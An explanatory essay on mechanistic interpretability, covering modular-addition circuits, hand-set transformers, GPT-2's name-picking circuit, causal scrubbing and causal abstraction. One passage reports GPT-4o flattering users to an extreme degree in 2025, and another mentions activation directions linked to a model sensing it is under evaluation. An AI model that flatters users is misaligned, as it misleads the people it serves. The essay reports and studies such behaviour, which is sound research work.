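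Small design choices determine which procedure training finds. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to be hybrids. Many more fitted neither description, because their numbers did not lie on circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the team's strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The team found some with numbers arranged along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and left detailed analysis of these for later.

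*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that the variety goes so deep, claiming that one abstract algorithm covers the different cases. The Clock and the Pizza have a lot in common, including the circles and the use of several frequencies. Whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail a description has to keep, and predicting the effects of damage requires the detail that separates them.

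Modular multiplication provides the opposite warning, that researchers can miss a network's structure because of how they analyze it. Small networks learn this task too, but earlier researchers found a mix of every possible frequency inside them and suspected a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes the mix to the mathematics those researchers used. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single number. With a modulus of 7, that number can be 3, because 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵ once multiples of 7 are dropped. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper's analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be doing addition again, this time on the exponents.

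### Transformers with hand-set weights

Some people have written a transformer's weights by hand instead of training it. In February 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the contest to everyone.

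Entrants could train their weights or set them by hand. Either way, the model had to produce its answer one digit at a time through ordinary attention, and the surrounding program could not do any of the arithmetic. The leaderboard eventually listed a hand-set transformer with 10 parameters, while the smallest trained one had 62. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained one with 57. These counts make the entries look somewhat smaller than they are, because the rules exempt fixed codes for the position of each digit, and part of a solution can be built into those codes or into the design of the network.

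One hand-set entry with 36 parameters shows how a person can write arithmetic directly into a transformer. Attention computes a score for each earlier position and raises *e* to that score to get a weight. The designer subtracted log 10 from the score for every step of distance, so each step back divides the weight by ten. Attention then multiplies each digit by its weight and adds the results. If the digits are 4, 7 and 3, starting with the nearest, the sum is proportional to 4 + 0.7 + 0.03, or 4.73. Each digit's place value comes from its distance, so the network needs no separate parameter for it.

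Papailiopoulos describes a hand-set entry as "a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition", whether or not training would produce it. For addition, the designers of these entries meet Bushnaq's demand, since they wrote a working machine without an optimiser, but they learned almost nothing about trained adders. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyses a one-layer transformer that learned to add from examples. That network calculates each digit of the answer in a separate stream and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits, which nobody would have guessed from a 10-parameter design.

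Networks that people write by hand can also look very different from trained ones. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network for readers to decipher. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how one student plotted the last layer and saw at once that nobody had trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers. The layer was also divided into three sections, which gave him somewhere to start. Skill at reading networks like this one may not carry over to trained networks.

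### From network to Python

Nanda's team needed a great deal of manual effort for one small network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this work in *Opening the AI black box* with MIPS, software that turns a trained network into a Python program.

MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. The weights of such a network still look random, partly because many different settings of the weights produce identical behaviour, so MIPS rewrites them in a simpler standard form. It then records the hidden states while the network runs and looks for whole numbers or bits that they encode. In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters, one for each combination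 of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry.

A similar trick recovers whole numbers. Suppose the recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2. MIPS therefore treats the network as storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are discrete, a table can list what the network does in each one. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python loop.

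Michaud's team tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of whole numbers into another list. It produced a fully accurate program for 32 of them. The team had already discarded any task that its networks could not learn, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to convert a very small network that had learned its task. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the 62 tasks from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

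MIPS derived its programs from the recurrent networks' own states, so they contain information about the networks, unlike the programs from GPT-4 Turbo, which was not given the networks. The scoring didn't distinguish between the two kinds of program, because it tested only whether a program solved the task, and these networks made no mistakes that a faithful copy could reproduce. The case that a MIPS program describes its network therefore depends on how MIPS derived the program, not on its score.

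The method also depends on hidden states that fall into neat clusters or grids. This is expected when the task consists of bits and whole numbers, but it is much less clear that a language model's activations form such patterns. Michaud and colleagues made their networks readable partly by making them tiny. Other researchers have tried training larger networks with most of the connections set to zero.

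### From network to English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, replaced part of a language model with explanations in ordinary sentences rather than code, and measured how well the model still worked.

Paulo and Belrose began with one of the model's feedforward layers, the blocks of neurons that sit between the attention steps. To work around superposition, they trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for the layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. An automated system wrote a short explanation of what activates each of these neurons. A second language model then read each explanation, along with the text the first model was processing, and predicted how active the neuron would be. Paulo and Belrose fed these predictions into the rest of the model in place of the real activations.

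*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, reports that using the explanations raised the model's loss about as much as replacing the transcoder's entire output with zeros, which removes the layer's contribution. If the explanations had captured what the neurons do, the model would have predicted the next word about as well as before. The researchers got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder in place of the transcoder.

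The modular addition formulas had passed this kind of test easily, and even improved the network. A formula gives an exact value for every input, whereas a description such as "fires on dates" does not specify how strongly the neuron fires on "March", or whether it fires on "9.11" in a sum. The description may seem accurate to someone who looks up the neuron's strongest examples. But the rest of the network receives a number from every neuron at every word, including words on which the neuron should not fire, and small errors across many neurons can add up.

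So the result does not prove that the explanations were false, and the model that turned them into numbers may be partly responsible for it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations need more detail. Nobody knows how much more detail would be enough, or whether people would still find the text easier to follow than the weights.

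## Which level of description is enough

Paulo and Belrose could not run a language model on short English descriptions of its neurons. But few people need a description that a model can run on, and a coarser one may be enough for their purposes. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of account in his 1982 book *Vision*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The network that adds on a clock face illustrates all three.

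The computational level covers what problem a system solves, and why. The network adds hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes to reach an output. A network that uses the Clock algorithm multiplies numbers taken from two positions on a circle, while one that uses the Pizza algorithm averages the positions. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps, which for a network are the weights, the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them.

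Researchers know the implementation level of a network almost completely, since they can read every weight. For an adder, they also know the computational level. Most interpretability research concerns the level in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation at this level faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's. By this standard, it is wrong to explain a Pizza network as a Clock, even though that explanation gives the right answer to every sum.

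### What neuroscience found in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard methods can get from the lowest level to the middle one. They ran seven analyses on the 6502, including the transistor deletions. They chose this chip because engineers understand it at every level. An earlier team had photographed it through a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 transistors and their wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record every transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

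"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also describes what a satisfying account of the processor would be. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and acts on it, for instance by adding the contents of two registers, which are small one-byte stores. The unit that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most computer science students learn this account. The table compares it with what the analyses found.

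| Analysis | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as those that store a state | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stop every game, and 186 stop only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors track brightness closely | They do not directly control brightness |
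| Look for transistors that switch together | Pairs seem almost unrelated, but the whole group does not | The interactions are simple, though the statistics resemble a brain's |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past to predict another's activity | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it does not affect them | The influence runs both ways |
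| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true, but Jonas and Kording judged them insufficient because nobody could combine them into the account of instructions, registers and adders that a student can give. They admit that they applied the methods naively and recorded only ten seconds of each game. They think disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

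Nanda and colleagues had two advantages in studying modular addition. Their network performed only that operation, and they knew the mathematics of waves that turned out to describe how it did so. Researchers studying a language model can choose its inputs freely, but they do not know what the equivalent of an adder would be.

The engineers' account is better than the rhythms and the six patterns because it describes parts that carry out the computation, such as registers and adders, and a person can follow an instruction through them. It leaves out most individual transistors, so the experiment does not imply that understanding has to reach the smallest parts. Nor does the experiment favour high-level summaries in general, since the rhythms and the six patterns are high-level summaries and were of little use.

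### The case for working from the top down

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the field should put far less effort into studying mechanisms. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections and the whole has properties that small groups of parts lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

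Another argument is that advanced models are too large to summarize fully. Their weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, but one kind barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

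Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In this approach, researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

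A model's size is a strong argument against trying to explain all of it in a paragraph, but people may still be able to understand it in parts. Engineers can think about the 6502's adder and ignore the rest of the chip until they need it. Unusual cases are a harder problem, including for representation engineering. A single direction for honesty summarizes a model far more drastically than a circuit diagram does, so it presumably misses more unusual cases. The comparison with weather also assumes that a trained network has useful high-level quantities, as weather has temperature and pressure, and Lillicrap and Kording give reason to doubt this.

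### Two replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, answers sceptics in general and does not name Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not discouraged from studying. This argument is only partly convincing, because nobody designed the weights.

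He has better evidence against the claim that the work has no practical results. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to trace a classifier's outputs back to its inputs, and used it to find a classifier that outperformed the best ones at the time. Researchers later discovered induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and their discovery led to improvements in a rival family of language models.

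On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the critics. He thinks the gains so far have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software carefully. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed by reading its answers. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, it did not use circuit analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects these tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

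*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the philosophers Kästner and Crook, addressed the objection from complexity before Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. It recommends studying a large network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into functions and finding the parts that perform them. Researchers don't have to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time, because they are looking for patterns that involve many parameters and often recur, like the rotated copies of the curve detectors. Kästner and Crook add that "relatively abstract descriptions will be sufficient" in many cases.

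One example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Once they knew this, they could easily explain the mistake and predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

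The explanation of CLIP's mistake is both mechanistic and high-level, since it identifies parts of the network and their role without mentioning individual weights. In practice, Kästner and Crook are fairly close to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who also look inside models for patterns across many neurons. They disagree mainly about whether researchers can expect to find out how such patterns work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole mechanistic project depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks handle new inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that nobody has established this. The modular adders are evidence for the conjecture in small networks with tidy tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it holds for language.

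### Two explanations of one network

Researchers who agree on the level of description can still disagree about the mechanism. One such dispute concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. For example, swapping the first and third of four cards turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3, which a single shuffle could also have produced. With five cards there are 120 possible shuffles, and so 14,400 pairs.

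Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in 2023 that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and combine the shuffles by multiplying the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and concluded instead that the network checks where individual cards end up.

One neuron, for instance, helps check whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves that card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the card it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The total is zero only when the two places match, which means the second shuffle moves the card from where the first left it to place 1. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so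 the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. When both neurons output zero, the card has gone from place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

Both accounts give the right answers, so we cannot tell which is better from the answers alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with this dispute and draws on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is accuracy, the probability that the explanation assigns to the data. Another is simplicity, which can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. A third is fruitfulness, which means correctly predicting things that the explanation's author had not yet observed.

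A good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning small changes make it worse. In Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits the underworld and her mother grieves, but another pair of gods would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas for most of the virtues. Co-explanation measures how well an explanation *E* links separate observations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

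log [ P(*x*₁, *x*₂, … | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) × …) ]

Suppose two neurons each fire on half of all inputs, and a researcher sees both fire at once. If the explanation is that they are unrelated, the probability of this is 1/4, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the explanation is that both respond to the same feature, the probability is 1/2, the fraction is 2 and its logarithm is one bit. Unification is the average of this logarithm over all possible observations.

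Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that most interpretability methods do badly on unification. Researchers usually find a circuit for one task at a time, even when two tasks share components. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better because one dictionary must cover every activation in a layer. But researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason, which makes the result easy to vary. A complete record of a network's calculations is perfectly accurate but a poor explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and treats each input separately.

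In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offer a third account of the shuffling networks that unifies much of the other two. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of arrows stored in the network. With five cards there can be five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and a shuffle of the cards rearranges the arrows in the same way. The network contains the matrices that Chughtai's team described. It also sorts shuffles into the groups that Stander's team described, because each neuron responds to where an arrow ends up.

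Wu and colleagues then tested accuracy and simplicity together. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it saves work. With the new account, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu's team could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

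This is a good reason to prefer the third account, although more than half of the networks did not reach the 95% mark. The virtues are a less certain guide because they can conflict, and nobody has worked out how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. If networks are as messy as Hendrycks and Hiscott believe, the simpler of two explanations may well be the false one. The problem is also not limited to shuffles, since several different circuits can sometimes explain the same behaviour.

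### How far down to go

A description at Marr's computational level is enough for someone who uses a system only on inputs like those its developers have tested, much as a shopkeeper can use a calculator without knowing how it carries digits. Audits that rely only on a model's behaviour also work at this level. A high-level description of the internals, such as a direction associated with honesty or with being under evaluation, can be enough to steer a model or show that a test is flawed. People can judge these uses by their results without knowing what else the direction represents.

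High-level descriptions are less reliable for predicting what a network will do in new conditions. For example, someone who knows only that a network adds correctly cannot predict what will happen when a researcher removes all but one of the circles it uses to represent numbers. The result depends on whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so predicting it requires knowing the algorithm, though not every weight.

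A guarantee requires more, because a real network never follows its algorithm exactly. Wu and colleagues' program therefore constructs an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation claims. It calculates the right answer's lead, which is how far its score exceeds the others in that network, and how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The guarantee covers only those pairs for which the lead is too large for this difference to overturn. Ruling out a failure therefore requires both an explanation simple enough to reason with and a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to obtain useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

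## Testing whether a mechanistic explanation is true

Nobody can give guarantees like Wu and colleagues' for a large language model, so researchers test explanations of such models by experiment. They replace some of the model's activations and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should if the explanation is true. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes.

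### How GPT-2 picks a name

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find the answer is to list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and give the one that is left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argued that the model does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

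Three groups of heads do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from John.
- Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now usually Mary, into the output.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They took the signal a head sent directly to a later part of the model, replaced it with the signal that head would have sent for a sentence with three random names, and measured how much the model's preference for Mary fell. They added a head to the circuit if this replacement made a large difference.

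Wang and colleagues measured that preference using logits, the raw scores GPT-2 gives possible next words before converting them to probabilities. They averaged the amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the other name's. For the whole model, this average, *F*, is 3.56. A difference of 3.56 in a single sentence makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To test the circuit, the team ran GPT-2 with every attention head outside it fixed at its average activation. The team computed these averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they preserved where a name belongs but not which name. The feedforward layers, which GPT-2 needs for the task, ran normally, so the circuit explains only attention's part in the task.

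### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a good circuit. Here *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *C*∖*K* is the circuit with a set of parts *K* knocked out.

Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.

Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of parts of *C*.

Minimality: for every part *v* of *C*, |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large for at least one set *K* of the other parts.

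The circuit should perform like the model (faithfulness), continue to do so when both are damaged in the same way, and contain no idle parts. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a network may have more than one mechanism for the same job. Suppose a network contains two identical mechanisms, A and B, and works as long as either is intact. The table shows how three proposed circuits would do on these tests.

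| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: removing A stops the circuit but not the network | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: each matters once the other has gone |
| A, B and an idle part | Yes | Yes | No: removing the idle part never matters |

The GPT-2 circuit did well on faithfulness. Its score was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which the team describes as 87% of the model's performance. It also met the minimality condition, though some heads met it only weakly, changing the score by little more than 1% of the model's total.

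The circuit fell short on completeness. Its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test them all. When the team removed random sets, or whole groups such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the model, the two still performed similarly. But when it searched for the sets that would make the gap largest, adding one head at a time, it found gaps of up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what they had in common.

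The team also tested a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, and a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have preferred it. But it was the worse explanation, because it soon stopped matching the model when the team removed random sets of heads.

The team also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, and GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that detecting duplicates matters, although the team admits that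 someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. Some heads also behaved in ways that the team's account did not cover.

Later researchers have found that published circuits often fail to meet these conditions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model, so many of their parts were unnecessary. A circuit may also describe the model's behaviour on only one kind of sentence. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automated method found a circuit for the name task from GPT-2's behaviour on sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

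A mathematician who replied to Gao's essay on ambitious interpretability raised a more general form of this worry. Researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but none that holds for all of it. They would then have to know which explanation applies before using it, and an unusual input might fall under none of them.

### When other parts take over

Wang's team was surprised that knocking out all the name movers at once lowered the score by only 5%. These heads write the answer, so the circuit should have failed, but other heads had started copying names in their place. The team picked out the eight most influential and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of them had behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others had done different things, such as following the subject of the sentence.

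In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one, so an ablation measures what a part contributes minus whatever the rest of the network makes up. If an attention head adds 3 points to a score and its backups supply 2.8 after its removal, the score drops by only 0.2, and the head looks unimportant.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

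GPT-2 also has two heads that make the right answer less likely. The team guessed that these negative name movers help the model hedge, so that it loses less when it is wrong. Removing them makes the model look better at the task. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* used to hope that careful arguments short of proof could make answers about a model far more robust, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads. Self-repair is also a problem for anyone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by switching off the part that produces it, since a backup may produce it instead.

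### Causal scrubbing

The three conditions test which parts belong to a circuit, but not what each part does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests both. A researcher writes down what each important part of the network is supposed to represent. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if this account is true.

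Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C doesn't matter. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
2. For part D, pick another input with the answer yes, say (8, 0, 4). Its first number is greater than 3 and its second is not.
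3. For part A, pick any input whose first number is greater than 3, say (9, 7, 1). Give A the 9, but take the other two numbers from an unrelated input, since A should ignore them.
4. For part B, pick any input whose second number is not greater than 3, say (2, 3, 6), and again replace the numbers that B should ignore.
5. For part C, use any input at all.
6. Run part D on this mixture of activations, and check whether the network still answers yes.

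The researcher repeats this many times and averages the network's loss. If the account is right, the loss should stay about the same, even though the parts are now working on different inputs. Redwood prefers activations from other real inputs to averages or zeros because an average may be a value the network never produces, and later parts may respond to it unpredictably.

The score is

loss recovered = (*L*(shuffled) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(shuffled) − *L*(model)),

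where *L*(shuffled) is the loss after someone has matched the model's answers with the wrong questions at random. An account that preserves the model's performance scores 100%, and one that does no better than the shuffled answers scores 0%.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a row of brackets is balanced. The team thought that two attention heads check whether the row starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened, as one does in "())(". The score was 88% when the team also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

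The score means little unless we also know how specific the account is. An account that treats everything as important permits no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A detailed account that scores 72% may be more useful than a vague one that scores 88%.

Redwood also tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue earlier patterns in a text. In a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35% of the performance. The team raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information to the explanation, for instance by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than one. Induction heads were among the field's best-known findings, so the low initial result suggests that researchers had accepted the simple explanation too easily.

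A high score does not prove that an account is true either. If every date in the test data contains a slash, the test cannot distinguish a date detector from a slash detector. An account can also score too high by leaving out parts of the model that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. The team hoped to catch such omissions by letting an opponent add details to an account until its score dropped.

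A few months after publication, one of the developers admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the percentages mean. It was unclear whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right but missing some details, or basically wrong. But another researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a version of the test.

### Swaps that should change the answer

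Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the answer, and requires the explanation to predict the new one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

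A network with two neurons decides whether two statements are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

neuron 1 = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

neuron 2 = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

and answers "true" if the two neurons add up to more than 1. When both statements are true the total is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. The proposed explanation is that neuron 1 represents the first statement, neuron 2 represents the second, and the network checks that both are true.

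To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, say (0, 1), and a source input, say (1, 0), then repeats the base run with neuron 1 set to its value from the source run. According to the explanation, both statements are now true, so the network should answer "true". But neuron 1 is at 0.45 and neuron 2 is at 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so the network answers "false".

The table shows every case in which a swap of neuron 1 should produce the answer "true".

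| Source input, for neuron 1 | Base input, for neuron 2 | Total | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.05 | True |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | False |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | False |

There are 16 ways to choose the base and source inputs and two neurons to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The explanation correctly predicts the network's output for 26 of them and fails for six, three for each neuron. The share it predicts correctly, here 81.25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy. After a single training step aimed at one of the failed swaps, the explanation was correct for all 32. It is therefore true of the updated network but false of the original, although both give the same answers to ordinary inputs.

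In a language model, researchers can try only a sample of the possible swaps. They must also handle features that lie along directions rather than in single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method that learns an alignment map, a rotation of the activations that gives the variable in the explanation its own coordinates. Researchers rotate the activations, swap those coordinates, and rotate back. Without such a search, a failed test may show only that they looked in the wrong place, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. But the more places a search covers, the more likely it is to find a match by luck.

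### When many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests would pick out a single explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which neurons perform the computation or what those neurons compute.

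The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate results. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The team found 159 ways to match these algorithms to the network's neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

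Méloux's team repeated the experiment with other networks and found that none had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

The circuit results are partly due to a weak test. The 85 circuits had to be faithful, but they did not have to be complete in Wang's sense, a requirement that might have ruled out many of them. The weak test does not explain the 159 matches, which passed every swap. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. A language model learns far more than four things, so it may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has shown this.

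Several explanations can be equally simple, so preferring the simplest may not identify a single one. Méloux and colleagues note that one could instead accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network well enough. This is reasonable as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions in the cases that matter. The Clock and Pizza accounts don't meet this condition, because they give different predictions once someone damages the network.

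### Matching any network to any algorithm

An alignment map that only rotates the activations can miss features that do not lie along straight directions, so researchers have good reason to allow more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that almost every network passes the test for almost every algorithm if researchers allow any map.

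The proof depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart. Each layer must also have, for every possible output, some state that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. It must also solve the task. Sutter's team considers these assumptions reasonable for most networks in use, though some networks do not meet them.

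The proof works because, if every input produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The network only has to pass the information along, because the map does the algorithm's computation.

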